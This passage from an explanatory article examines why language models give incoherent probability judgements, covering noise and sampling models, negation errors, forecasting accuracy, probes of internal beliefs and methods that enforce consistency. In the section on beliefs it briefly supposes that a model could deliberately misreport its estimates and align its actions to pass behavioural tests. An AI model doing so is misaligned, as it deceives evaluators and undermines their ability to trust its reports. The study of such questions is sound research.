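Random errors therefore produce a systematic bias towards 0.5. If *d* is 0.1, a true probability of 0.90 is estimated as 0.82 on average, and a true 0.10 as 0.18. When most days are wet, more wet days are misread as dry than dry days as wet, so the estimated probability of a wet day is too low.

The biases cancel for a claim and its complement, so the two estimates add up to exactly one on average. They also cancel in the addition law, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0. They do not cancel when a combination adds more probabilities than it subtracts, because each estimate adds *d*. The example below assumes that P(A) = 0.50, P(B) = 0.30, P(A and B) = 0.10 and *d* = 0.1.

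| Combination that should equal zero | Average estimates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A + B − (A and B) − (A or B) | 0.50 + 0.34 − 0.18 − 0.66 | 0 |
| A + (B and not A) − (A or B) | 0.50 + 0.26 − 0.66 | 0.10 |
| (A and B) + (A and not B) + (B and not A) − (A or B) | 0.18 + 0.42 + 0.26 − 0.66 | 0.20 |

Costello and Watts found this pattern in people's estimates. The addition law held closely on average even though the individual estimates were biased, and a range of combinations with one leftover *d* all differed from zero by about the same amount. Unrelated rules of thumb would be unlikely to produce errors that cancelled this closely.

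The *Bayesian sampler*, which Zhu, Sanborn and Chater published in 2020, reaches the same averages by another route. *Bayesian Inference Causes Incoherence in Human Probability Judgments* outlines the idea, which is that the brain does not store probabilities but imagines a few cases and counts them. Someone who imagines only eight cases should not trust the count completely, so they combine it with a prior expectation. If they draw N cases from an underlying probability θ, and the prior is equivalent to β extra cases on each side, the average answer is

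(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β).

With eight cases and a β of 1, this is 0.1 + 0.8θ, which matches the noise model with a *d* of 0.1. Here the pull towards the middle is a sensible response to a small sample, although it makes the answers incoherent.

Neither model easily explains the results of the Linda problem. Both multiply the gap between a narrower and a broader claim by the same positive number, 0.8 in these examples, so the average answers stay in the right order. Random error can reverse a close pair, but hardly more than half the time, whereas 89% of the undergraduates got the Linda problem wrong. Tversky and Kahneman had already rejected the view, which they attribute to the statistician Dennis Lindley, that "inside every incoherent person there is a coherent one trying to get out". Crupi and Tentori (2016), in *Noisy Probability Judgment, the Conjunction Fallacy, and Rationality*, accept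 much of what Costello and Watts say but also deny that noise explains the conjunction fallacy. They add that judgements with this bias would be systematically wrong even if noise caused it.

### Noise and sampling in language models

In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) tested these accounts on GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two sizes of Llama 2. They used 24 pairs of events, half about the weather on a random day in England in 2025 and half about politics and society, such as Britain and Greece leaving the European Union. The models gave separate probabilities for each event and for combinations with "and", "or" and "not".

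All four models showed the human pattern. Combinations with equal numbers of added and subtracted terms came out near zero, those with one extra added term were further from zero, and those with two extra were the furthest. The larger model in each family was closer to zero.

Zhu and Griffiths also repeated each question five times at a temperature of 1. Answers varied most when their average was near 0.5 and least when it was near 0 or 1. The sampler predicts this, because a count of imagined cases varies most when the probability is 0.5. In the simplest version of Costello and Watts's model, the variance is the same for every event. Zhu and Griffiths favour the sampler, although they say the responses don't clearly distinguish the two models. The pattern is weak evidence for the sampler, since answers averaging 0.98 have little room to vary upwards.

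They suggest that training a model to predict the next word makes it do something like Bayesian inference, with the prompt as evidence. The mathematical link assumes that word order can be ignored and that the model's output accurately reflects an underlying probability. They acknowledge that the first assumption may fail for individual tokens.

A preference for moderate numbers would also explain the averages. A program that always answers 0.5 would get 0, 0.5 and 1 on the three combinations in the table, which is the same pattern in an extreme form. Zhu and Griffiths note that constant answers would have this effect in people. For models, part of the preference may come from the prompt, since Freedman and Toni invited the model to give moderate probabilities when it was unsure.

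Neither account explains the totals found when a claim's probability is added to that of its negation. Symmetrical noise and a symmetrical prior both predict an average total of one. Zhu and Griffiths did not ask for the probability of a negation alone, but later tests did, and found average totals above or below one. A lopsided prior could let the sampler produce such totals. If the prior adds two imaginary cases in favour of every claim, including negations, and one against, eight real samples give an average total of (8 + 2 × 2)/(8 + 3) = 12/11, or about 1.09. The average total would exceed one by the same amount for every claim, however probable the claim is.

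Random error also can't explain mistakes that persist when the same question is repeated. Potash found that the persistent incoherence in seven recent models varied from item to item and was unrelated to how long the models reasoned. A pull towards the middle could still produce some of that variation, because its effect depends on the probabilities in each item.

### Remembered puzzles

The Linda problem has been famous since the 1980s, so a model may have learned the answer without learning the rule. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility on the decision model Jev. Jev had to choose whether a person was more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and belong to an activist group.

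Jev chose correctly in all 500 trials with the original problem and wrongly in all 500 with an edited version, so noise cannot explain the mistakes. In the edited version, it gave the correct option an average probability of only 2% to 3%. Swapping the order of the options never changed its choice in either version.

The contrast would make sense if Jev relied on memory for the original and resemblance for the edited version, but Imperatrice and colleagues say the contrast does not establish memorisation. A single edit can change several things at once, and 500 repetitions of one wording show only how Jev handles that wording.

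They therefore wrote 30 more scenarios, which varied in subject, language, grammar and how plausible the added event was. Jev chose wrongly in 54% of 15,000 trials. It was always wrong on nine scenarios and always right on eleven, so it can get the answer right on problems it is unlikely to have seen. Accuracy was 52% when the broader claim came first and 40% when the combination did, and in two scenarios changing only the order moved accuracy between 0% and 100%. Some of the errors therefore come from sensitivity to layout, which has nothing to do with probability.

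Jev was given both claims at once, so the objection about "bank teller" applies here, and its probabilities measure how likely each option is to be the correct answer rather than how likely each claim is to be true. A model can also make the error on a familiar problem, as GPT-3 did even though the Linda problem was very probably in its training text.

### Trouble with "not"

A model that does not account for "not" will give a claim and its negation similar probabilities, so their total can be far from 1. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) cites a case in which Llama 2 70B answered "true" when asked whether an albatross is an organism and also whether it is not one.

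*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) tested models on pairs of prompts that differed only in the negation. When a model answered the positive prompt correctly, it should have given a different answer to the negated one, but models did so in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases. They also tended to give a default answer, which raised accuracy when it happened to fit the prompt but lowered it when the negation excluded that answer.

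Results on formal reasoning are better. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that most models with overall scores above 90% handled negation well. GPT-4o was an exception. Without worked examples, it scored at or below chance on three of the patterns with negation. Freedman and Toni also tested GPT-4o without examples, so poor handling of "not" may have contributed to its complement failures.

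Asher and Bhar (2024), in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, argue that the problem is built into language models. A model spreads its probability over all possible strings of words. "It is raining" and "it is not raining" share that probability with every other string, so their probabilities must sum to less than one. The proof is sound for the probability of *producing* a sentence, but paired-claim tests rarely use that number. The proof does not rule out a model writing "70%" after one question and "30%" after the other.

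Trouble with "not" can't explain most cases where a model gives a narrower claim a higher probability than a broader one, because those pairs of claims usually contain no negation. A model may therefore fail the complement test and the monotonicity tests for different reasons.

### Why was specialisation harder than generalisation?

The seven models Freedman and Toni tested ordered the probabilities correctly for 58% of narrower claims and 72% of broader claims, although both tests apply the same inequality. The errors have at least three plausible causes.

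The first possible explanation is that the broader claims were further from the base claim in probability than the narrower claims were. Freedman and Toni wanted both kinds to stay close to the base claim, but they checked this by eye. In the handedness example, the broader claim adds the possibility that the two groups have the same average IQ, which many people would consider the most likely outcome. If GPT-4o often widened claims that much and narrowed them only slightly, the broader claims would be easier to put in order.

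Added detail could produce the same scores. A narrower claim usually contains an extra detail, which ought to lower its probability. But if the detail is believable, resemblance may raise the probability instead.

Weakened wording could instead raise the broader claim's probability. Broader claims often contain phrases such as "at least some" or "the same or slightly higher", and a model may treat cautious sentences as safer. The model would then correctly give the broader claim the higher probability without having detected the entailment. There is little direct evidence for this. Jhang mentions research on words that express certainty, but it concerns the accuracy of answers to questions, not the probabilities of related claims.

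An invented example shows why we can't use the scores to tell these causes apart. If we ignore ties and assume that each final answer has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, all three rows give pass rates of about 58% and 72%.

| Cause | Coherent gap, narrower claim | Coherent gap, broader claim | Pull from the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal gaps | 3.0 points | 8.2 points | None |
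| Added detail | 8.2 points | 8.2 points | Raises the narrower claim by 5.2 |
| Weakened wording | 3.0 points | 3.0 points | Raises the broader claim by 5.2 |

A mixture of coherent probabilities and a preference for longer claims would also fit the results. If the coherent gaps were both 5.6 points and the model favoured any longer claim by 2.6 points, the gap would shrink for narrower claims and widen by the same amount for broader claims made with "or".

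Freedman and Toni did not separate these explanations, and neither Jhang's experiment nor the one on Jev was designed to. The closest evidence comes from Imannezhad and colleagues' election questions, where GPT-5 broke the rules for "and" and "or" almost equally often. That design happens to equalise the gaps. The addition law can be rearranged as

P(A) − P(A and B) = P(A or B) − P(B),

so every gap in the "and" comparisons has an equal partner in the "or" comparisons. With equal gaps, the difference between the two kinds of test disappeared. This favours unequal gaps as the cause, but only weakly, because the election claims also contained no colourful details or cautious phrases, and GPT-5 is a much newer model than the seven in the original test.

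A better experiment would keep the gaps equal in this way and vary the wording. The wording could follow Tversky and Kahneman's "whether or not" statement about Linda. When separate groups each rated one statement, "bank teller" averaged 3.3 and "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" averaged 3.9, although the two mean the same. A tester could likewise add "whether or not" and the extra detail to the broader claim without changing its probability. If the model then gave the narrower claim the higher probability less often, the mere mention of the detail must have been part of the problem.

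## What does a violation say about the model's accuracy and beliefs?

When a model's probabilities break a rule, at least one of them is wrong. Suppose a model gives 0.40 to the claim that a strike will end this week and 0.50 to the claim that it will end this week with a pay rise. The right probability for the second claim cannot be higher than for the first, so the model's errors on the two claims must add up to at least 0.10, and at least one error must be 0.05 or more. Similarly, if the probabilities of a claim and its negation sum to 1.20 instead of 1, the two errors add up to at least 0.20.

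A violation does not show which probability is wrong. The one for the base claim may be too low, the one for the narrower claim may be too high, or both. The errors can also be much larger than the violation. Suppose the model gives 0.40 to the base claim and 0.50 to the narrower one, a violation of 0.10. If the right probabilities were 0.90 and 0.80, the model would be off by 0.50 and 0.30. A pair that passes the test can have errors of any size.

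### A coherent forecast that always scores better

Incoherent probabilities are less accurate than they could be, however events turn out. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved that for every incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set has a lower penalty for inaccuracy in every possible outcome, and that no other set improves on a coherent one in this way.

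In their example, a forecaster gives 0.95 to a narrower claim and 0.55 to a broader one. The claims could be "rain with thunder" and "rain". The penalty is the sum of the squared errors on the two claims, which is twice the Brier score.

| What happens | Incoherent: 0.95 and 0.55 | Coherent: 0.60 and 0.90 | Coherent: 0.75 and 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain with thunder | 0.205 | 0.170 | 0.125 |
| Rain without thunder | 1.105 | 0.370 | 0.625 |
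| No rain | 1.205 | 1.170 | 1.125 |

The forecast of 0.60 and 0.90 comes from Predd and colleagues, and the last column replaces both incoherent probabilities with their average. Both coherent forecasts do better in every row, but they give different probabilities for thunder. So the theorem guarantees that a better forecast exists, but it doesn't identify the right probabilities.

We can see why this works by plotting each forecast as a point, with the narrower claim's probability on the horizontal axis and the broader claim's on the vertical axis. The three possible outcomes are the points (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0). Coherent forecasts are weighted averages of these outcomes, so they fill the triangle with these points as corners. The penalty is the squared distance from the forecast to the outcome that occurs. An incoherent forecast lies outside the triangle, and moving it to the nearest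 point inside, here (0.75, 0.75), brings it closer to all three corners. The penalty falls by at least the square of the distance moved, which is 0.20² + 0.20² = 0.08.

Predd and colleagues proved this for every *proper* scoring rule, meaning one under which forecasters expect the lowest penalty when they report the probability they actually believe. Someone who thinks rain has a probability of 0.60 expects a squared penalty of 0.24 after reporting 0.60, and 0.2425 after reporting 0.65. If the penalty were the plain difference instead of its square, exaggerating to 0.65 would lower the expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47.

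The guarantee also fails under that rule, because a rival's two probabilities would have to sum to more than 1.50 to beat 0.95 and 0.55 when both claims are true, and to less than 1.50 to beat them when both are false. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) extends the theorem to some scoring rules that do not add up a separate penalty for each claim.

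The guaranteed loss of accuracy is usually small. For a reversal of 0.10, the nearest coherent forecast moves each probability by 0.05. This is certain to lower the Brier score by only 0.0025 per claim, while always answering 0.5 gives a score of 0.25. The theorem also shows only that some coherent forecasts are more accurate than an incoherent one, not that every one is. A model that gives 0.95 to a narrower claim and 0.90 to a broader one is incoherent, but if both claims are true, it is much more accurate than a coherent forecaster who gives 0.50 to each. If incoherent models turn out to be much less accurate, there must be reasons beyond this guaranteed loss.

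### Are less coherent models worse forecasters?

Paleka and colleagues checked this with 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and 1,000 forecasting questions generated from news articles. All the events happened in mid-2024, after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the outcomes. The forecasters were eight models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with and without written reasoning. For each of the ten checks, nearly all of them answered 200 sets of related questions based on the site questions and 300 based on the news questions.

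The researchers then correlated each forecaster's average violation with its Brier score. A positive correlation means that forecasters with larger violations were less accurate. These are the figures for the arbitrage metric.

| Check | Forecasting sites | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| A claim and its negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Entailment | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| "A and B" | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| "A or B" | 0.14 | −0.24 |
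| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Negation and entailment, the two checks closest to a paired-claim test, give mixed results. On the questions from the sites, forecasters that did badly on either check tended to be less accurate. On the news questions, results on the entailment check had little connection with accuracy, and forecasters with larger negation violations were, if anything, slightly more accurate. The second metric, which allows for noise, gives similar results, with values of −0.13 for negation and 0.30 for entailment on the news questions.

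With so few forecasters, most of these figures are very uncertain. If there were a dozen forecasters, two unrelated measures would have a correlation above 0.5 or below -0.5 about one time in ten. The 0.92 is also the highest of 40 correlations (ten checks, two metrics and two sets of questions), so luck probably raised it a little, although the conditional check did well in all four of its results.

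Better models may simply be better at everything, as Paleka and colleagues acknowledge. They correlated the same Brier scores with the models' error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and got 0.55 for the site questions and 0.38 for the news questions. So MMLU predicted forecasting accuracy about as well as the negation and entailment checks did on the site questions, and better than they did on the news questions. The conditional check was a better predictor than MMLU on both sets.

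The link looks stronger among newer models, since Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91 between coherence and accuracy across 15 models. But a comparison between models does little to help someone using a single model decide which of its answers to doubt.

### Which of a model's answers should we doubt?

Potash compared answers within each of seven models from 2026, using problems with known correct probabilities. In one of them, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year, and the prompt lists how often each source has been right before. Separate queries ask for the probability that the plant will close, the probability that a certain newspaper is a careful source, and the probability of closure if the newspaper is careful and if it is careless. The correct answers are 0.307, 0.258, 0.114 and 0.374. They satisfy the *law of total probability*,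 which requires the direct answer to equal the average over the separate cases, weighted by how likely each case is:

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 came closest to obeying this law. On average, their direct answers differed by 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, respectively, from those implied by their other answers. Measured in log-odds, the gap for Claude Haiku 5.5, the least coherent model, was about three times as large as Opus's.

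In all seven models, larger gaps went with larger errors in the direct answer. The rank correlation was between 0.40, for Haiku, and 0.62, for GPT-6.1 Sol. When the gap was above 0.5 log-odds, the direct answer's error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when the gap was below 0.1. (The two most coherent models had only two and four gaps above 0.5, so their ratios mean little.)

Part of this correlation is mechanical, as Potash notes. The direct and implied answers can only be far apart if at least one of them is far from the truth. If both had independent, normally distributed errors of the same typical size, the rank correlation between the gap and the direct answer's error would already be about 0.37, close to Haiku's result. Difficulty must account for some of the rest, because vague evidence such as "usually" tends to make a problem harder and also makes the answers less consistent. The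 gap can still be a useful warning, but some of its value may come from picking out hard questions, which a user could often recognise without the test.

The gap still does not show whether the direct or the implied answer is better. When Gemini 3.8 Flash had a large gap, the implied answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time. For Haiku, the direct answer was usually better. In one problem, technicians had chosen fast or slow charging for 300 batteries from two production lines, and the question was how likely a randomly chosen battery was to keep its capacity if it were charged slowly. DeepSeek V4-Pro answered 0.6735, which is the share that kept their capacity among the batteries the technicians had charged slowly. That share is too high because the line that did better with slow charging was overrepresented among those batteries. DeepSeek's answers about the separate lines were right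 and implied the correct figure, 0.605.

The seven models nearly always passed the simple checks, so those checks would have caught almost none of these errors. Passing the harder check didn't guarantee accuracy either. When the direct and implied answers nearly agreed, the direct answer was still off by 0.21 to 0.41 log-odds on average, or about 5 to 10 percentage points near the middle of the scale. Some of that error comes from turning words into numbers. If a model treats "usually" as 70% when the author meant 85%, its answers can be consistent with each other and still be wrong.

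### A bad belief, a bad report or no settled belief

So far we have treated the probability a model states as its estimate. A violation could mean that the model's underlying estimates conflict. It could also mean that the estimates fit together but the model reports them inaccurately, or that the model has no settled estimate and forms a new one for each question.

There is good evidence that the probabilities a model reports can misrepresent its estimates. Li and colleagues read probabilities from the same Qwen weights in two ways and got opposite errors on complements, so at least one readout must have misrepresented whatever estimate the model had. In Guo and Cui's experiment, Gemma's complement errors shrank when the instructions were clearer about which claim to score.

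Comparing narrower and broader claims can help to show whether a violation comes from the scale a model uses to report its estimates. Suppose a model has coherent estimates but reports the square root of each. Estimates of 0.36 for a claim and 0.64 for its negation become 0.60 and 0.80, which sum to 1.40 instead of 1. A narrower claim with an estimate of 0.25 becomes 0.50, still below the original claim's 0.60. Any scale that always turns a higher estimate into a higher report keeps the claims in the same order, even if the sums are wrong. If the model reports a higher probability for the narrower claim, there must be another explanation, such as noise, conflicting estimates or a scale that changes with the wording.

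*Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) treats a model as a mixture of views, each with its own probability, rather than as having a single settled estimate. If every view is coherent and the model is as likely to use a given view for one question as for the other, its average answers are coherent too. Incoherence can arise when the question affects which view the model uses. In this invented example, a cautious view and a hopeful view both put the strike claims in the right order.

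| | Ends with a pay rise | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious view | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Hopeful view | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Average if each view answers half the time | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Average if the hopeful view answers 80% of the time on the left and 20% on the right | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Mentioning a pay rise might bring out the hopeful view in this way. Asking more often would not remove the reversal.

Filbry and colleagues point out that asking the questions in separate chats tests whether one probability distribution can represent all of the model's answers, while asking them in a single chat tests only whether the model stays coherent within that context. A model that fails in separate chats but passes in a single chat may be making a new estimate each time. It may also just be adjusting its second answer to fit the first, as GPT-5 could do in the election experiment.

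A tester can narrow down the cause by changing the test and seeing whether the violation remains.

| What happens to the violation | Likely source |
|---|---|
| It disappears when the tester averages repeated answers | Random variation |
| It appears with one readout and not with another | The report |
| It affects complements but never the order of narrower and broader claims | A distorted scale |
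| It disappears when one message contains both claims | Estimates formed separately for each question |
| It survives all these changes, and the model's decisions fit the conflicting numbers | The estimates themselves |

The last row requires comparing a model's statements with its behavior. Several studies from 2026 have done this for single claims.

### Do models act on the probabilities they give?

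If a stated probability is a model's real estimate, it should reflect all the information the model has about the outcome. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) turned this into a test in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. Suppose a model gives a set of patients the same 30% chance of heart disease, but diagnoses the disease in only some of them. If those patients turn out to have it more often than the rest, the diagnoses reflected information that the 30% left out.

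The test covered four medical tasks, using DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5 at two reasoning settings. In all 16 combinations of task and model, the decisions contained information beyond the stated probabilities. Adding Llama's decisions to its stated probabilities reduced the error in predicting who was ill by 15% on average. For the other models, the reduction was 5% to 6% and not always distinguishable from zero.

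This could happen even if the models were not withholding information. If a stated probability is a rounded or noisy version of the model's estimate, a decision made in a separate query is a second reading of that estimate and will usually add information about it. The study also included a coherence check based on the law of total probability, and models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on it, so a probability can guide a model's decisions without being consistent with the model's other probabilities.

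Small models often make decisions that contradict the probabilities they state. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tested six models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families before any special training. In one case, a student has passed none of their courses. Offering unnecessary support carries a penalty of 100, and failing to help a student who then drops out carries a penalty of 1,000, so offering support is the better choice whenever the probability of dropping out is above 100/1,100, or about 9%. When the models answered without written reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability in the same reply. With reasoning, the figure for the three best models fell to between 5% and 8%, which suggests that much of the problem was in working out the decision.

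The models' probabilities also changed when they were told how bad a mistake would be, although the evidence was the same. In direct answers, the shift exceeded sampling noise by 0.16 to 0.24. How bad a mistake would be isn't evidence about whether a student will drop out, so either the models' estimates changed for a bad reason or the numbers they wrote partly reflected something else, such as how much the outcome mattered.

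Larger models look much more consistent. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For three of the questions, the model had to say how likely something was. For the other thirteen, it had to make a decision, such as whether to test the patient. They then looked for a single number for each case that would predict all the model's answers, and called this number the latent belief.

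For the most capable models, one number per case was enough to rank the answers to unseen questions correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, and allowing two did not noticeably improve the predictions. The probability these models wrote down had over 90% of the predictive power of the number inferred from all their other answers. Weaker models were harder to predict, and many would act only at a higher probability when the same decision was described as a bet.

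But what counts as the model is less clear than this suggests. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case several times, then asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. So a test that has a model reason about a claim and its negation in separate sessions partly compares two pieces of reasoning.

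### Looking for beliefs inside the model

Instead of relying on the written report, researchers can read the estimate from the model's internal states, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing a sentence. They train a small program, called a *probe*, to predict from those numbers whether a sentence is true. If the internal estimates were coherent and the written ones were not, the error would be in the reporting.

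Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, tested 12 models on city locations, medical treatments and word definitions. Their probe gives each sentence probabilities of being true, false or neither. They applied it to pairs of statements and to sentences of the form "Given x, P", then calculated how far the probabilities had to move to become coherent. The probabilities were rarely exactly coherent, but the typical adjustment was only 0.015 to 0.062, depending on the subject.

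The models may not be coherent inside, even if the probe's probabilities are. The probe learned from labels that the researchers had assigned according to a consistent logic, so some of the coherence may come from the labels. The problem is worse for *contrast-consistent search*, which trains a probe specifically to make the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to one. A good complement score from such a probe would be weak evidence about the model. Most of these sentences also have clear answers, unlike a disputed claim about ancient diets. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that ordinary true-or-false probes cannot handle statements with no definite truth value.

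Probes can also react to the wrong things. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) put a premise such as "Four children are playing in some water" before a conclusion such as "The children are wet". The relevant premise raised the probe's probability for the conclusion, as it should. But when the probe had been trained on statements without premises, an unrelated premise or a string of random characters often shifted the probability by about as much. Schouten and colleagues also discuss earlier critics, who said that a probe might detect what people commonly believe instead of what the model treats as true.

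Even so, the probes seem to pick up something the models use. When Schouten and colleagues altered a model's internal representation of a premise to make it look less true, the probability of the conclusions it supported fell by up to about ten percentage points. Dies and colleagues also found a link to behaviour. They measured how often a model's probability for a claim stayed high when they paired the claim with other statements the model did not reject. Among claims with similar probabilities, the less stable ones moved more when a user kept challenging them, in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject.

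### Should we call these numbers beliefs?

The main argument for attributing beliefs to a model is that doing so helps predict what it will do. On one philosophical view, which Smolin and Wilder attribute to Goldstein and Lederman, a system has beliefs if and only if treating it as a rational agent with those beliefs predicts its actions well enough. The strongest models come close to this standard in the three settings that Smolin and Wilder tried, and the predictions still worked for kinds of decision and subjects that were not used to fit them. On this view, a model can have beliefs even if its probabilities are incoherent. People often give incoherent probabilities too, as in the Linda problem, and we still take them to have beliefs about Linda.

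Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic can accept all these results and still deny that the models believe anything. In practice, a bigger problem with tests of behaviour is that a model could deliberately misreport its estimates, choose its actions to match, and still pass every test in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. And if a number changes when someone mentions the consequences of a mistake, it probably doesn't express a belief about whether the mistake will happen.

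"Belief" seems a fair description of what the written probability measures for the strongest models and a single well-defined event. The evidence does not yet extend to sets of related claims, because Smolin and Wilder's 16 questions about a case all concern the same event. A model could have stable estimates for rain and for rain with thunder, act sensibly on each, and still wrongly give rain with thunder the higher probability.

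## What happens when a model is made to be consistent?

A tester who finds contradictions can try to remove them by adjusting the answers, training the model or giving the calculation to another program. How each repair affects accuracy can also hint at where the errors came from. The easiest repair is to ask all the linked questions in one message. This removed nearly all the incoherence in Andrews and Sarkar's test, but most users have only one question.

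### Moving answers to the nearest coherent ones

As with the two rain forecasts, the nearest coherent answers to a reversed pair are found by replacing both with their average, so 0.50 for a narrower claim and 0.40 for the base claim each become 0.45. If a model gives 0.70 to a claim and 0.60 to its complement, the sum is 1.30, and the smallest repair subtracts half the excess, 0.15, from each answer, leaving 0.55 and 0.45. The 0.55 is the average of the direct answer, 0.70, and the 0.40 implied by the answer about the complement.

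Adjusting probabilities to satisfy one rule can make them break another. Suppose a model gives the base claim a probability of 0.40, the narrower claim 0.50 and the complement 0.90. The narrower claim should not be more probable than the base claim, so averaging the two sets both to 0.45. The base claim and its complement then sum to 1.35 instead of 1. Subtracting half the excess from each lowers the base claim to 0.275, which is again below the narrower claim. Solving for both rules together gives 1/3 to the base and narrower claims and 2/3 to the complement.

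In Paleka and colleagues' arbitrage metric, the trader averages log-odds instead of probabilities. This makes little difference for answers of 0.70 to a claim and 0.60 to its negation, which become 0.555 and 0.445 instead of 0.55 and 0.45. But answers of 0.95 and 0.35, which also sum to 1.30, become 0.86 and 0.14 instead of 0.80 and 0.20. Averaging log-odds gives extra weight to extreme answers, which is sensible only if those answers are well founded.

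Predd and colleagues' theorem implies that moving a model's answers to the nearest coherent ones lowers their total squared error, whichever claims turn out to be true. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) shows that this also holds for a repair that enforces only some of the rules. But the number of correct judgements can still fall. When Dragonevskiy repaired 206 pairs of answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, accuracy rose from 0.527 to 0.612 on claims and their negations but fell from 0.500 to 0.468 on pairs that word the same claim in two ways.

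A bias towards "yes" would explain the gain. If a model gives 0.90 to a true claim and 0.60 to its negation, it is wrong about the negation. The repair changes these to 0.65 and 0.35, both on the right side of 0.5. With two wordings of one true claim, the repair can lower accuracy. Answers of 0.55 and 0.35 both become 0.45, so the model goes from one correct judgement to none, even though its total squared error falls from 0.625 to 0.605. The drop in the experiment came from 14 claims at most, so it may be due to chance.

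### ArbitrageForecaster

Paleka and colleagues built this kind of repair into a forecasting system called ArbitrageForecaster. It answers a question in three steps:

1. It writes one or more related questions, such as the negation.
2. It asks an ordinary model each question separately.
3. It works out the coherent prices that would give a trader the largest guaranteed profit, and returns the price for the original question.

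The repaired answers are not automatically consistent. Suppose the model gives 0.50 to a question, 0.60 to a paraphrase and 0.70 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The system answers the original question by averaging the first two numbers, which gives about 0.55, and the paraphrase by averaging the last two, which gives about 0.65. Repairing the repaired answers in further rounds can bring the numbers closer together. Repeated repair suits negation especially well, because the negation of a negation is nearly the original question.

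One round with all ten checks takes 49 model calls per question. Four rounds would take almost six million calls and cost about $2,500 per question, even with the cheap GPT-4o mini, so Paleka and colleagues tried only a few combinations of checks. The table shows how often answers to questions based on news articles broke each rule after four rounds.

| Check | GPT-4o mini alone | Repaired on negation | Repaired on paraphrase | Repaired on total probability |
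|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 43% | 9% | 44% | 53% |
| Paraphrase | 27% | 17% | 3% | 18% |
| Total probability | 27% | 25% | 28% | 20% |
| Entailment | 10% | 3% | 2% | 6% |
| "A and B" | 20% | 65% | 12% | 5% |
| "A or B" | 13% | 4% | 9% | 9% |
| Conditional probability | 88% | 96% | 95% | 87% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.173 |

Each repair worked on the check it targeted but had unpredictable effects on the others. Repairing negation, for example, helped with entailment but more than tripled the violations for "A and B". Paleka and colleagues conclude that the method does not reliably improve accuracy or results on other checks.

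Repairing negation reduced accuracy, even though averaging two equally good forecasts normally improves it. GPT-4o mini's answers to the negated questions were probably much worse than its answers to the originals, so averaging the two brought errors from the negated answers into the repaired forecasts.

This could also explain the trouble with "A and B". Suppose the model gives A 0.40, B 0.25 and "A and B" 0.20. These probabilities are in the right order, because "A and B" is no more probable than A or B alone. But suppose the model also gives only 0.40 to the awkward claim that A and B will not both happen, which implies 0.60 for "A and B". The repair then raises the probability of "A and B" from 0.20 to 0.38, well above B's 0.25, and creates a violation. Raising the probability of "A or B" in the same way would remove violations, and violations involving "A or B" did become rarer.

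### Penalising guaranteed profit

Training a model to be consistent changes the model itself, so users don't have to ask extra questions. Dragonevskiy gives an example of how ordinary training can produce incoherence. Suppose half of the training text comes from an author who asserts a claim, and half from an author who denies it. The first author wrote 70% of the formal text and 30% of the informal text. A model that predicts text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.70 after a formal question and 0.30 after an informal one. More data would not help, because both numbers are correct predictions about the text.

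A model can be trained to be more consistent by adding a penalty that compares its answers with each other. In Dragonevskiy's experiments, the penalty is the guaranteed profit from betting against the model at fixed prices. For a claim and its negation, this is half the amount by which their probabilities fail to sum to 1. For one claim in two formats, a Russian yes-or-no question and an English true-or-false question, it is half the difference between the two answers. Training reduces a weighted sum of this penalty and the usual error on factual questions.

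The penalty alone nearly eliminated the profit on negations, but in two of the four training runs the model's answers no longer reflected the facts. Dragonevskiy found two kinds of collapse, one with every answer at 0.5 and one with extreme answers that agreed with each other but not with the truth. The next experiment therefore added an *anchor*, the squared error on the paired claims whose truth was known.

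| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Before training | Facts only | Facts and anchor | Facts, anchor and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical profit on negations | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.118 | 0.0015 |
| Mean profit between formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.137 | 0.041 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 0.553 | 0.832 | not given | 0.848 |

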